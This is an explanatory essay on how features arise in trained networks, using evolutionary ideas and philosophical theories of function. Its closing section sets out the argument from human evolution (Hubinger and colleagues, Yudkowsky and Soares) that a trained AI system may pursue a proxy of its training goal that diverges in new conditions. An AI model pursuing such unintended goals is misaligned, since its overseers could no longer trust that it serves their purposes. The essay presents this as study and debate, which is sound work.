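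The empirical claim is testable in principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* describes a proposal by Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober to compare two models of each trait, one that includes only selection and one that adds chance and constraints. If the selection-only model predicts as well as the fuller one for most traits, empirical adaptationism is right. After an extensive search, Orzack and Sober found only four published analyses with the measurements needed for this comparison. With neural networks, researchers can test a suspected cause more directly by removing it from training and checking whether the feature still appears.

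### What a finished network cannot show

In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra argues that researchers who look only at finished networks are prone to telling pleasing stories about them. She describes several ways a feature could mislead them. It may be a side effect of training that the network never used, much as most of our DNA has no influence on our bodies. It may be vestigial, which is plausible for language models because they first predict from short runs of neighbouring words and pick up more of the language's structure later. A feature may also depend on an earlier one, as a complex eye could evolve only after simple light sensing, or compete with another, as when an animal with a keen sense of smell loses sharp eyesight.

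Saphra thinks that some claims can be supported without the training history. People knew long before Darwin that eyes see, and a finished network is enough to show that a neuron is active when a certain property is present. She also thinks that watching training is not always enough, since causal claims require interventions.

Saphra's *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* uses a bird's eggs as its model of good evidence. Each female tawny-flanked prinia lays eggs with her own pattern of swirls and speckles. The naturalist Charles Swynnerton thought the patterns help her tell her eggs from those of the cuckoo finch, which lays in other birds' nests, while European scientists took them for camouflage. Later evidence supported Swynnerton. The cuckoo finch's favourite hosts lay eggs with more individual markings than other birds' eggs, and nesting birds have more elaborate eggs on continents where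 such parasites have a longer history. When host species spread to islands without parasites, their eggs lost the markings over generations. The island cases come closest to an experiment, because the birds kept evolving after the suspected cause was gone.

### Stopping syntax heads from forming

Saphra and her co-authors ran the equivalent experiment on BERT, a language model from 2018 that learns by filling in hidden words. Like other transformers, it has many attention heads, each of which sets how much the model draws on every other word when it processes a given word. In a trained BERT, some heads specialise in grammar. In the phrase "builds ugly nests", one head may link "nests" to its verb, "builds", and another to its adjective, "ugly".

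Two studies from 2019 suggested that these syntax heads matter. One found that they track grammatical links quite accurately, and the other found that removing them does more damage than removing other heads. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues considered this evidence weak in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023). The heads might have been useful only early in training, and other parts of the network might later have learned to cancel out their leftover signals. Removing the heads would then make the model worse even though it no longer needed them, because the other parts would still be correcting for signals that were gone. There was also reason to doubt that the heads matter at all. Among 25 BERT models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the examples, those whose heads tracked grammar better did not have a lower loss or better grammar.

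Chen and colleagues first watched the heads form in three training runs. The loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. At the start of this drop, the heads' accuracy on grammatical links rose sharply. As soon as that accuracy levelled off, the model began to improve quickly on BLiMP, a test made of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. The model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 0.5.

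They then added a term to the loss:

L = L(hidden words) + λ·Σ(attention between linked words)

The sum adds up the highest attention weight for each pair of grammatically linked words, which a parsing program had labelled in advance. A positive λ (lambda) makes the term a penalty that discourages syntax heads, and a negative λ makes it a bonus that encourages them. Setting λ to zero restores ordinary training, so the researchers could also apply the penalty for a limited time. They fine-tuned each model on GLUE, a set of language tasks, before testing it on them. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three runs were as follows:

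| Training | Loss on hidden words | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Penalty throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Bonus throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Penalty for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

With the penalty throughout training, the heads never formed and grammar never suddenly improved, whereas both changes came early with the bonus. This is good evidence that BERT's grammar depends on the heads. However, the penalty discourages all strong attention between linked words, which may be the most informative words in the sentence, so part of the harm could come from lost information rather than the lack of specialised heads. The score of 0.67 is also still well above chance, so the model must have had other ways to judge many of the pairs.

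The bonus raised the loss the most. Some increase is unsurprising, because a network rewarded for one thing is under less pressure to be good at another. But the result does mean that having more of the heads does not always make a model better.

The timed penalties revealed a competing strategy. About 6,000 steps into training, a penalised model's loss had a sudden drop of its own. Chen and colleagues think that such models learn to use the whole passage and rely less on which words are close to the hidden one. When they lifted the penalty after 3,000 steps, before this drop, the syntax heads formed sooner and more strongly than usual, and the model had a slightly lower loss, although the advantage faded with longer training. When they lifted it well after the drop, the heads never made their usual jump. Lifting it during the drop produced the worst models on every measure.

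Removing heads from the finished model would not have revealed any of this, because removal tests whether a network trained with the heads can do without them. If the heads are prevented from forming during training, the rest of the network can develop differently. Prevention can also expose a feature that mattered only for learning something else. Saphra compares such a feature to the webbing an animal needs for gliding before its descendants can evolve wings.

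Gradient descent cannot act on later benefits, so the heads must have formed because they immediately helped the model predict hidden words, or alongside something that did. The improvement on BLiMP came too late to explain why the heads formed, although the abilities behind it may help explain why they stayed.

### Neurons that respond to one class

Networks that classify images often contain neurons that respond strongly to one class, such as cats, and weakly to the rest. It is natural to assume that the network needs these neurons to recognise cats. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested the assumption with a similar method. They scored each neuron's selectivity as

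(a − b) / (a + b)

where a is its average activity for its favourite class and b is its average activity for all the others. A neuron that averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else scores 0.5. One that treats all classes alike scores 0, and one that responds only to cats scores 1. Leavitt and Morcos added the average selectivity to the loss as a penalty or a bonus, and trained 20 copies of the network at each setting.

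In ResNet18, a penalty that cut average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent. Accuracy fell below its normal level only when selectivity went below about 0.10. The penalty did not improve accuracy in two other networks. In ResNet20, selectivity could fall by a factor of 2.5 with no effect on accuracy, and in a version of VGG16, a fivefold reduction lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. A bonus for selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks, and the strongest bonus reduced ResNet18's accuracy to about 25 per cent.

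A network might avoid the penalty by spreading its selectivity over combinations of neurons that aren't selective individually, so Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations they could find. These combinations also became less selective as the penalty increased, though hardly at all in the last two layers before the output.

In a Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra cites this work as showing that networks perform better if researchers stop selective neurons from developing. Performance improved in only one of three networks, and only when selectivity was moderately reduced. She suggests that selectivity may be vestigial, but penalizing it throughout training cannot distinguish a vestigial feature from one that was never useful.

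Omkar Ranadive and colleagues, including Leavitt and Morcos, later varied when selectivity was suppressed. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), they report that selective neurons in a larger image network appeared within the first few passes through the training data and then became much rarer. Suppressing selectivity early seriously harmed training, but doing so later had little effect on final accuracy. The selective neurons left in the finished network look vestigial, but the network could not have learned as well without the earlier ones, for reasons the researchers did not identify.

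### By-products that follow from a constraint

Before laying a stone, builders can work out that a dome on four arches will have four spandrels. Biologists can sometimes predict a trait in the same way. T cells, which help detect infections, must react to foreign molecules and ignore the body's own, even when the foreign ones are very rare. They tell the two apart mainly by how long a molecule stays bound to the cell. In experiments, molecules that unbind slightly too soon to trigger a response weaken the response to molecules that would otherwise trigger one. This effect is called antagonism, and it seems like a defect.

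François, Hemery and colleagues (2015), in *Phenotypic spandrel*, proved that antagonism follows from the sorting task itself. In their simplest model, the cell's internal signal T is the average binding time:

T = (L₁μ₁ + L₂μ₂) / (L₁ + L₂)

L₁ and L₂ are the numbers of two kinds of molecule, μ₁ and μ₂ (mu) are their binding times, and the cell responds if T, the average binding time, is at least 4. A hundred molecules with a binding time of 4 give T = 4, and so would ten or a million, so the cell sorts by binding time regardless of quantity. Adding a hundred molecules with a binding time of 3 to the original hundred lowers T to 3.5, and the response stops.

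The general proof covers any cell whose signal is exactly at the threshold for molecules of critical quality, however many there are. Adding more of these molecules doesn't change the signal, so adding slightly worse ones must push it below the threshold. The proof assumes that the signal varies smoothly with each molecule's binding time. A cell that could respond only to the longest binding time would have no antagonism. Anyone who says that a feature follows from a constraint therefore has to state the whole constraint, including assumptions such as smoothness.

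Where no proof is available, researchers can compare results with and without the constraint. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, did this with small networks produced by simulated natural selection, not gradient descent. The networks received eight pixels as input and were selected for accuracy in detecting whether certain patterns were present on both the left and the right. In half of the runs, selection also favoured networks with less wiring. After 25,000 generations, 56 per cent of the networks with this wiring cost had separate modules for left and right, compared with none of the networks without it. A wiring cost also increased modularity on a task that needed information from all the pixels. This suggests that selection for less wiring is enough to produce some modularity, whether or not modules suit the task.

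But by-products can be useful. When the task changed to finding a pattern on either side, networks with a wiring cost typically adapted in 3 generations, compared with 65 for networks without one. Clune and colleagues therefore hesitate to call modularity a spandrel.

Transformers may contain a similar case. In most of them, a head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to still has to put its weight somewhere. In many language models, much of it goes to the first word of the text, even when that word is unimportant. Xiangming Gu and colleagues reported in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2025) that this did not happen in models of up to a billion parameters whose attention weights did not have to add up to 1. Federico Barbero and colleagues argued in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) that attending to the first word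 is useful because it stops the model from blending information from different words too much. Both groups could be right, because the constraint forces the weight to go somewhere and training may have favoured a place where it helps.

### Five checks on a feature's history

An assessor who suspects that training shaped a feature for a certain effect can check the suspicion as follows.

1. **Find out when the feature appears.** This means measuring it at many checkpoints and looking for the sharpest upward bend. Chen and colleagues choose the step t that maximises [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)], where f is the measurement and Δ is a fixed number of steps. If a feature scores 12, 13, 31 and 33 at four evenly spaced checkpoints, the bend is at the second, where the rise per interval goes from 1 to 18. The assessor should also try a graded measure, because steady progress can look sudden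 on a test that gives no partial credit.
2. **See what improves at the same time.** If the loss drops as the feature appears, training may have favoured the feature, or something that came with it. An ability that improves only later cannot explain how the feature began.
3. **Prevent the feature and train again.** One run should prevent it throughout, and another should suppress it only after it has formed. A third run, with a penalty of similar strength on something unrelated, shows how much harm comes from having any penalty at all.
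4. **Repeat the training with other random seeds.** If the feature is missing from some runs that do equally well, the network does not need it. Finding it in every run settles less, because by-products of a constraint recur too. In computer simulations of evolving T-cell networks, antagonism appeared every time, although nobody had selected for it.
5. **Ask whether a constraint alone would produce the feature.** The assessor can try to derive it, remove the constraint, or train a network on a task where the feature would be useless.

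The second and third checks together give different results for different kinds of feature:

| Kind of feature | Loss when it appears | If prevented throughout | If suppressed after it forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation still in use | Falls | Model ends up worse | Model gets worse |
| Vestigial, but needed for later learning | Falls | Model ends up worse | Little change |
| Vestigial, with nothing depending on it | Falls | Little change by the end | Little change |
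| By-product | No fall of its own | Little change | Little change |

These are the typical results, but the second column needs careful interpretation. A network that cannot develop its usual feature may reach the same score another way. If the score does not fall, the feature was not necessary, but training may still have favoured it in the runs where it formed. BERT's syntax heads belong in one of the first two rows. To find out which, someone could start the penalty after the heads have formed and let training continue, so that any parts that only correct for the heads have time to adjust.

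Researchers can save checkpoints during training and repeat a run with changes, whereas palaeontologists have an incomplete fossil record and cannot rerun the history they study. Several collections of language model checkpoints are public, and in 2025 PolyPythias added 45 training runs with new random seeds. But its largest models have 410 million parameters, far fewer than commercial ones. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that even companies that give researchers some access to a model's internals rarely share intermediate checkpoints, and that it is rarer still to see more than one run of a large model. Small events early in training can permanently change how a model develops, so a single run may be unrepresentative. In a commercial model, a feature that one round of training favoured may also be useless by the end of the next.

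More checkpoints would not help researchers decide what counts as one feature. Gould and Lewontin mention the human chin, which looks like a single trait but results from two regions of the jaw that grow in different ways, so it is a mistake to ask what selection favoured the chin for. Chen and colleagues could penalise syntax heads because linguists had already worked out which words belong together. For most of what goes on in a large network, nobody has such a guide, and a researcher might carefully trace the history of something that, like the chin, is not a single trait.

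## Deciding what a network's parts are for, and when they malfunction

Suppose a researcher shows that training favoured one of BERT's syntax heads because it linked verbs to their objects. If the head later stops doing this, it has changed, but calling the change a malfunction requires a standard that the head ought to meet. Some philosophers take this standard from a part's history, and others from the purposes of the people who use the whole system.

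### Functions from past selection

*A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (Garson, 2016) says that a theory of biological function should do three things. It should distinguish functions from lucky accidents. A nose helps its owner breathe and also holds up glasses, but only helping with breathing is its function. The theory should also explain why a trait exists, because biologists who say that zebra stripes are for deterring biting flies mean to explain why zebras have stripes. Finally, it should allow for malfunction, since a broken arm still has the functions of an arm even though it can't perform them.

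The philosophers Karen Neander and Ruth Millikan developed a theory in the 1980s that does all three. On their view, a part's selected-effect function is the effect that explains, through past selection, why the part is there. Because this function depends on past selection rather than present ability, a malformed heart that has never pumped is still for pumping blood.

Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*, sets out Millikan's definition. Applied to a heart, and somewhat simplified, it has three conditions:

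1. Some of the heart's ancestors pumped blood.
2. Hearts with this structure pumped blood more often than rivals with a different structure, and did so because of the structure.
3. This difference helps to explain why the heart exists.

An ancestor of a part is something linked to it by copying. Millikan counts B as a copy of A if B resembles A because of A, so that if A had been different, B would have been correspondingly different. Genes are copies in this sense, and hearts have ancestors because copied genes build them. The copying requirement excludes the water cycle, where each stage helps cause the next but nothing has a function.

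Each step of gradient descent arguably copies the previous one, but only in the loose sense that different parameters before the step would have led to different parameters after it. The Earth's orbit passes the same test, because the planet's position and speed this year depend on its position and speed last year, so copying in this sense is not enough to give something a function. The second condition also requires rivals, and it is unclear what the rivals of a network's parts would be.

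### Whether a network's parts form a population

Garson drops the copying requirement. For him, a trait's function is an activity that led it to reproduce more, or last longer, than its rivals within a population. One of his examples, which Roloff retells, is an octopus with a neuron that responds to crabs. The neuron has two equally strong connections, one triggering attack and the other retreat. The octopus attacks a crab and gets hurt, and the pain weakens the attack connection. The retreat connection hasn't copied itself, but it has outlasted its rival because it causes retreat, so Garson says that causing retreat is its function.

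The phrase "within a population" is meant to exclude cases like the wave-sorted beach, where hard rocks outlast soft ones but no rock malfunctions by crumbling. Garson first replied that the members of a population must affect one another's chances of lasting, which scattered rocks do not. Neander then offered the counterexample of a pile of rocks in which the hard ones grind down the soft ones. Garson added that each member must affect many of the others, and critics responded by imagining the rocks in a tumbler, where any rock can hit any other. In *Functions and Populations* (Garson, 2024), he accepts that the added requirement doesn't exclude such cases and sets out to revise his idea of a population.

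The parts of a network do affect one another's prospects. Suppose two circuits with strengths a and b both contribute to an answer that should be 1, and the loss is

(1 − a − b)²

The slope is the same for both strengths, so every step raises them by the same amount. If a starts at 0.6 and b at 0, they end at 0.8 and 0.2. Without the other circuit, b would have grown to 1.

Nearly all the parameters in a network affect one another in this way, because they share a loss. So although the two circuits seem to compete as Garson's theory requires, Garson's definition gives no reason to single them out. Roloff makes the same objection about the octopus. Its two connections compete with each other, but also with other structures in its brain, and even with rival octopuses, since the connections die if the octopus does. The definition therefore gives no reason to single out the two connections whose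 competition explains the retreat.

Roloff also argues that survival explains less than copying does. Copying can spread a trait through a population, whereas differences in survival can only shrink the population. And an individual survives with nearly all its properties, so its survival doesn't explain why it has any particular one. Gradient descent partly escapes this objection, because it computes a separate slope for each parameter and adjusts the parameter accordingly. But training doesn't usually remove parameters, and a circuit that it strengthens is more like a growing crystal than a surviving rock. Roloff discusses crystals that grow at different speeds and leaves open whether their growth makes a trait more common.

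He prefers to explain the octopus with what Millikan calls derived functions. Brains probably have a mechanism that evolved to strengthen connections that lead to successful behaviour, and the connection for retreating inherits its function from that mechanism. This explanation doesn't require a population of connections. A training algorithm also has a function, because engineers wrote it to lower the loss. If it strengthens a circuit because the circuit detects French, then detecting French could be the circuit's derived function. That function would depend partly on what the engineers wanted from the algorithm, but not on whether they knew about the circuit.

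Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who treats natural selection and learning from feedback as two separate sources of functions rather than looking for a general definition that covers both. A broad definition would count too many effects as functions. For example, a gas leak can persist because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. On Shea's account, the function of a network's feature is whatever effect led feedback to preserve it, whether or not the network contains a population.

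This version is the easiest to apply to gradient descent, as long as the effect that counts as a part's function is specific. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, say that a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in minimising the loss. But every useful part of a network lowers the loss, just as every useful organ raises fitness, so the function of a particular part is what it does to lower the loss, such as detecting French.

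### What a network's states are about

Philosophers also use functions to explain how a state of a brain or machine can be about something, an approach called teleosemantics. If activity in a frog's brain helped the frog's ancestors survive by carrying information about flies, the same activity today represents a fly. The frog may respond in the same way to a pellet. On this theory, that is an error because the activity's function is to signal flies.

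Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* applies the approach to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model uses to stand for words. According to Umeå University's page for a talk of the same title, the method is Word2Vec, which dates from 2013 and involves no attention heads or fine-tuning. Word2Vec learns from which words occur near one another, so "tea" and "coffee" get similar lists because both often appear near "cup". Mallory concludes that an embedding represents facts about the contexts in which a word appears, so the list for "grapefruit" is about the word's use rather than the fruit.

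He adds that embeddings are what Millikan calls pushmi-pullyu representations, which both describe how things are and direct what happens next. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* explains these roles through a producer that makes a sign and a consumer that uses it. A descriptive sign helps the consumer do its job when the sign matches the facts, while a directive sign guides the consumer in making the facts match the sign. In a pushmi-pullyu representation, the two roles are not yet separate.

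In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether a language model's states can be about the world beyond the text, even without anyone to interpret them. They start from a thought experiment by Stevan Harnad, in which someone who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more symbols. A language model trained on text seems to be in the same position, except that it works with vectors, which are lists of numbers.

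"The Vector Grounding Problem" argues that some language models' internal states can refer to things in the world, particularly in models fine-tuned on human preferences, because such models have the right causal and historical relations to the world. It also argues that processing images and having a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for this. It does not claim that the models understand anything.

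Whether fine-tuning on human feedback connects a model to the world depends on what the people giving the feedback respond to. Suppose a model gives Sydney as the capital of Australia in one response and Canberra in another. If a person prefers Canberra because they know the answer, the reward depends on a fact about Australia, whereas the loss in next-word prediction depended only on what people had written. But if the person prefers whichever response is more confident, the reward depends on style, and any state that training strengthens as a result is for producing confident prose.

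According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that some language models can achieve this kind of grounding in limited domains without human feedback. Their view is compatible with Mallory's, since a state that in Word2Vec is only about words could have a counterpart in a chatbot with a different training history.

### AlexNet, DQN and the difference between functions and goals

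Butlin argues that training can give a whole system a goal as well as giving its parts functions, but only if it is the right kind of training. He contrasts two early deep learning systems.

AlexNet is a network from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. It learned by supervised learning, from images labeled with the correct category. After each image, gradient descent made the correct label more likely, and patterns of activity that correlated with pandas came to produce the label "panda". The philosopher Fred Dretske held that something acts, rather than merely behaves, if it has learned to respond to an internal state because that state correlates with a feature of the environment. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets this condition. AlexNet does too, and Butlin takes this as a sign that the condition is too weak, because AlexNet doesn't seem to pursue anything.

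DQN, from 2015, learned to play Atari games by reinforcement learning. It received the pixels on the screen and the changes in the score, and nobody told it the right move. It estimated Q(s, a), the total later reward to expect from action a in situation s, and corrected each estimate by a share of the error

R + γ·Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the immediate reward, γ gives later rewards less weight, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the next situation.

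Suppose a game starts with two doors. The right door gives 1 point and ends the game. The left door gives no points but leads to a room with a button that gives 10 points and ends the game. All estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and each update corrects an estimate by half the error. The first time the system presses the button, the error is 10, so the estimate for pressing it rises to 5. The next time the system takes the left door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for that door rises to 2.25. The estimate for the right door can never exceed 1, so the system now prefers the left door because it leads to the button.

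Butlin says that a system is an agent, and has a goal, only if its learning responds to how its outputs lead to later inputs and works to increase some form of feedback over a whole episode. AlexNet does not meet this condition, because its label for one image had no effect on which image came next and its training took no account of sequences. Its panda detector still has a function and can malfunction. DQN also has parts with functions, but its sequences of moves can be judged by a further standard, which is whether they achieve a high score.

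Butlin says explicitly that a system can have a goal in this sense without having it in mind. Whether a system has a goal also depends on how it was trained. Engineers could use supervised learning to train a second network to copy DQN's recorded moves. The copy would play the same way but would have no goal, because its training took no account of consequences. DQN keeps its goal even after its training stops. An observer who sees only the play cannot tell the two networks apart, so once a system's behaviour is fixed, having a goal in Butlin's sense makes no difference to what it does next.

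Like AlexNet, a language model trained only on next-word prediction cannot learn to choose its outputs for their effects on later inputs. During training, the next input comes from the text, whatever the model predicted. Planning ahead could still help the model in use, when each word it produces becomes part of its next input.

Butlin mentions InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned by reinforcement learning, but doesn't say whether it is an agent. Whether such a model passes his test depends on what counts as one output. If a whole response is one output, the model gets its reward immediately and its response doesn't affect the next prompt. Training is then like learning which of several slot machines pays best, and Butlin doesn't generally count systems that solve such problems as agents. If each word is an output, every word changes the next input and the reward comes at the end of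 a sequence, so the model seems to pass.

Counting each word as a separate output fits the training better, because the model receives each word before it produces the next, and the final reward changes the probabilities of all of them. Butlin also accepts Monte Carlo control, which averages the total reward that followed each action and does not represent where the action led. The case is clearer for a model trained to reason in writing before it answers. When DeepSeek-R1 spells out a word before counting its letters, the spelling is useful mainly because it leads to a correct answer. The case is clearer still for a model that learns to run a program, read the result and try again, since its outputs affect the inputs it receives next even if a whole message counts as one output.

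A model trained by both methods can therefore have goals from reinforcement learning and many parts whose functions come from next-word prediction. Butlin allows for such mixtures. He holds that systems become agents gradually, as reinforcement learning explains more of what they do.

### Functions from use

All these accounts depend on history, which raises a well-known puzzle. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined a perfect replica of a person forming by chance in a swamp. The replica's heart would pump, but on Millikan's theory pumping would not be its function, because the replica would have no ancestors. Butlin accepts the similar result that the replica would not immediately be an agent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) considers the puzzle especially relevant to artificial systems, and argues that a representation's function also depends on the downstream parts that use it.

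Artefacts can also get functions from people's intentions, and Garson says that his own theory is not meant to cover them. But it is hard to explain the functions of a neural network's parts this way. In *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024), the philosopher Hurshman argues that the components of opaque networks have no functions derived from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how those components work. Engineers do not fit a neuron to detect French the way a watchmaker fits a spring to drive the gears. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) supports the premise that engineers lack this understanding. It describes neural networks as grown rather than built and notes that researchers typically do not know how the networks perform a task.

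Hurshman's argument does not affect selected-effect functions. It may also apply less to a part that researchers have since identified. If engineers find a circuit that detects French and keep it for that reason, they have at least one of the beliefs that were missing before.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, replies that intentions can give a part a function even if nobody knows what the part does. (Etiological functions are those that come from history.) On its account, a system has a deployment function if people design, deploy or use it to do something. A chatbot that people deploy to answer factual questions is therefore for answering them, even if its training rewarded only next-word prediction. A component in turn has its own deployment function if it contributes to the system's function by doing something in particular.

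The paper's example is Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have known this, but they wanted concrete that would last in the sea. According to the paper, that aim is enough to give the minerals the function of forming those structures.

The example is persuasive, but it separates intention from history less cleanly than it seems to. If Roman builders kept using the mixes that lasted and dropped those that crumbled, the minerals were there partly because of their effect, and a selected-effect theorist could also say what they were for. The first batch anyone made would be a better test, because it had no record of success behind it. Its minerals have a function under the deployment account as soon as builders put the concrete in the sea, but under the selected-effect account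 their contribution is luck, like a nose holding up glasses.

The paper claims that deployment functions allow for malfunction, unlike the weaker notion of a causal role, which is whatever a part contributes to a capacity a researcher wants to explain. A system is supposed to do what people deployed it for, so a part malfunctions when it fails to make its characteristic contribution. But the definition as stated excludes a part that has stopped contributing, so "characteristic" has to refer to what the part normally does. A builder can compare a bad block of concrete with thousands of good ones. If a network exists in only one version, the obvious comparison is with its own earlier behaviour, so identifying a malfunction again depends partly on history.

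The paper's strongest argument is that researchers who study a network's internals usually want to predict its failures or make it more useful, so they need to know how its parts affect the tasks people now give it.

### One component in two inboxes

The garden shop's spam filter and its copy at the law firm make a good test. Suppose that when a message mentions an unclaimed inheritance, one component, K, activates and raises the spam score. Feedback preserved K because such messages in the shop's old mail were nearly always scams. At the firm, only clients' letters mention inheritances, and the partners want the filter to ignore the subject.

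At the firm, K might respond to a client's letter, so that the letter ends up in spam. Or someone might damage K while compressing the filter to save memory, so that K no longer responds to anything.

| Source of the standard | What K is for | K responds to a client's letter | K stops responding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training history | Raising the spam score when inheritances come up | K works as it should, in the wrong inbox | Malfunction |
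| Causal role | Whatever the researcher is explaining | K helps cause the error | K has a different role, with no malfunction |
| Designers' beliefs about K | Nothing | The filter fails, but K has no function to fail at | No malfunction |
| Deployment at the firm | Nothing, since it contributes nothing there | The filter fails because of K | The filter improves |

The verdict in the last row is less secure than the others. If we describe K's job more broadly, as helping to tell spam from genuine mail, then K does malfunction when it responds to a client's letter. The conference paper's definition does not specify how broadly to describe a contribution, but it does imply that K's function varies with the user. If the shop still receives an occasional inheritance scam, K has a deployment function there, although it is useless next door, and damage to it would be a malfunction.

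It makes no difference that the firm's filter is a copy, or that the firm chose it because it was more accurate than any other. Those facts supply the copying and the rivals that Millikan's definition requires, but her definition also requires that K's effect explain the choice. K only caused mistakes in the firm's mail, and the firm got it because it came with the rest of the filter.

If the firm retrains the filter on its own mail, feedback will weaken K's connection to the spam score or give K a new use. For a while K could have conflicting functions, one from each inbox. Garson does not think such conflicts count against his theory. The brain's reward system, for instance, may have evolved to pursue food and then learned to pursue cocaine at the expense of food.

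An engineer who has to repair the filter needs the deployment verdict first, because it settles what the repair should achieve. If told that K had malfunctioned, the engineer would look for damage, and at the firm there is none. To find the cause, the engineer also needs to know K's causal role. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) recommends describing a component both by what activates it and by what happens afterwards. It warns that if the data are biased, the examples that activate a component most strongly can suggest a plausible but wrong explanation. In the shop's archive, K could easily look like a general scam detector, and only mail like the firm's would show that it isn't one.

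To decide who is responsible for a lost letter, an auditor needs both the historical and the deployment verdict. Together they show that no part broke but the filter was still unfit for this office, which suggests that the fault lies in the decision to install it without testing it on clients' mail. If K had stopped responding at the shop after someone carelessly compressed the filter, the two verdicts would suggest that whoever compressed it was responsible. The auditor also has to specify whose purpose sets the standard, since a client and a partner may disagree about how much spam is worth reading to save one letter.

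A philosopher of mind who asks what K's activity represents has reason to prefer the historical account. If deployment determined what the activity represents, that could change when the shop handed over the copy, even though nothing inside the filter had changed. Garson also points out that explaining mental representation through functions would be circular if those functions depended on people's intentions. This is less of a problem if the aim is only to explain what a machine's states mean to us, but Coelho Mollo and Millière want meaning that does not depend on an interpreter.

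The historical account still has to specify whether K's activity means "this message mentions an inheritance" or "this message is spam". On the first reading, K's signal about the client's letter is correct, and the error comes later, when the filter raises the score. Millikan's approach favours the second reading, because the parts that use K's signal can do their job of catching spam only when the message is spam. K's signal about the letter is then false even though K is working as training shaped it to, much as a frog with a healthy brain can be wrong about a pellet.

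## What evolution does and does not show about trained systems in new environments

A frog that snaps at a pellet and a spam filter that discards clients' letters are both in an environment that differs from the one that shaped them, which biologists call mismatch. In a well-known case, Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported in 1983 that males of an Australian jewel beetle species were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles, which were brown, shiny and bumpy like a female's wing cases. Some writers on AI risk think that humans are similarly mismatched when it comes to reproduction, and that we can learn from this what to expect from trained systems in new environments.

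### Organisms carry out their adaptations

*The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) gives two conditions for an organism to behave adaptively today, other than by luck. It needs adaptations that past selection built, and the present has to resemble the past in the respects on which those adaptations depend. For example, a new brown, bumpy object affects how a beetle recognises a mate, while a new road through the desert makes little difference.

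Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, adds that calling a trait an adaptation implies that particular features of past environments lasted long enough for selection to shape the trait. If the male beetle's attraction to large, brown, bumpy things is an adaptation, then nearly all such things must have been females of its species for most of the species' history.

Some biologists do not accept this emphasis on the past. Tooby and Cosmides quote Austin Hughes, who argued in 1987 that widespread behaviours affect fitness now, and that a biological explanation should appeal to those effects. They reply that a match between behaviour and present fitness itself needs explaining, because present benefits cannot have caused a trait that organisms already have. Similarly, geographers could see that the coasts of Africa and the Americas correspond, but did not understand why until they had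 the theory of plate tectonics.

Tooby and Cosmides also warn against treating fitness as an organism's own goal. People make this mistake because natural selection somewhat resembles the pursuit of that goal. They rarely make it about kidneys, but it is easier to make about minds, because some parts of a mind do pursue goals.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, popularised a slogan for this in his 2007 essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*. He uses the example of taste. Fifty thousand years ago, a liking for sugar and fat led people to the scarcest and most important foods. The same liking now leads them to ice cream, which contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything their ancestors could find. Human taste has not had time to evolve in response, and it does not adjust itself to serve reproduction.

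The contrast in the slogan is a little too sharp. A chess computer carries out instructions and also searches for winning moves. Likewise, an animal can have an adaptation that involves pursuing a goal, such as keeping warm. But the fact that selection favoured fitness does not show that the animal is trying to increase its fitness.

### The argument from human evolution

Evan Hubinger and colleagues applied this idea to machine learning in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They asked whether, if a trained network itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, that goal would match its training objective. Human evolution was one of their examples. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later made it central to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), whose fourth chapter is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For".

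The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection favoured human traits by a single measure, the number of copies of their genes that people left behind, whether through their own children or through relatives.
2. It produced people who want things such as tasty food, sex and love. In ancestral conditions, getting these things usually went along with leaving more copies.
3. Conditions then changed. Contraception separates sex from reproduction, and people who understand evolution perfectly well still use it.
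4. Training resembles natural selection, because it also keeps whatever scores well by some measure.
5. So a system trained for a goal may come to pursue something else that went along with that goal in training, and nobody may notice until conditions change.

On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares added that new technology can turn a small difference into a large one. Enjoying sweet and fatty food led our ancestors to eat healthily, but then people invented Oreos and Doritos.

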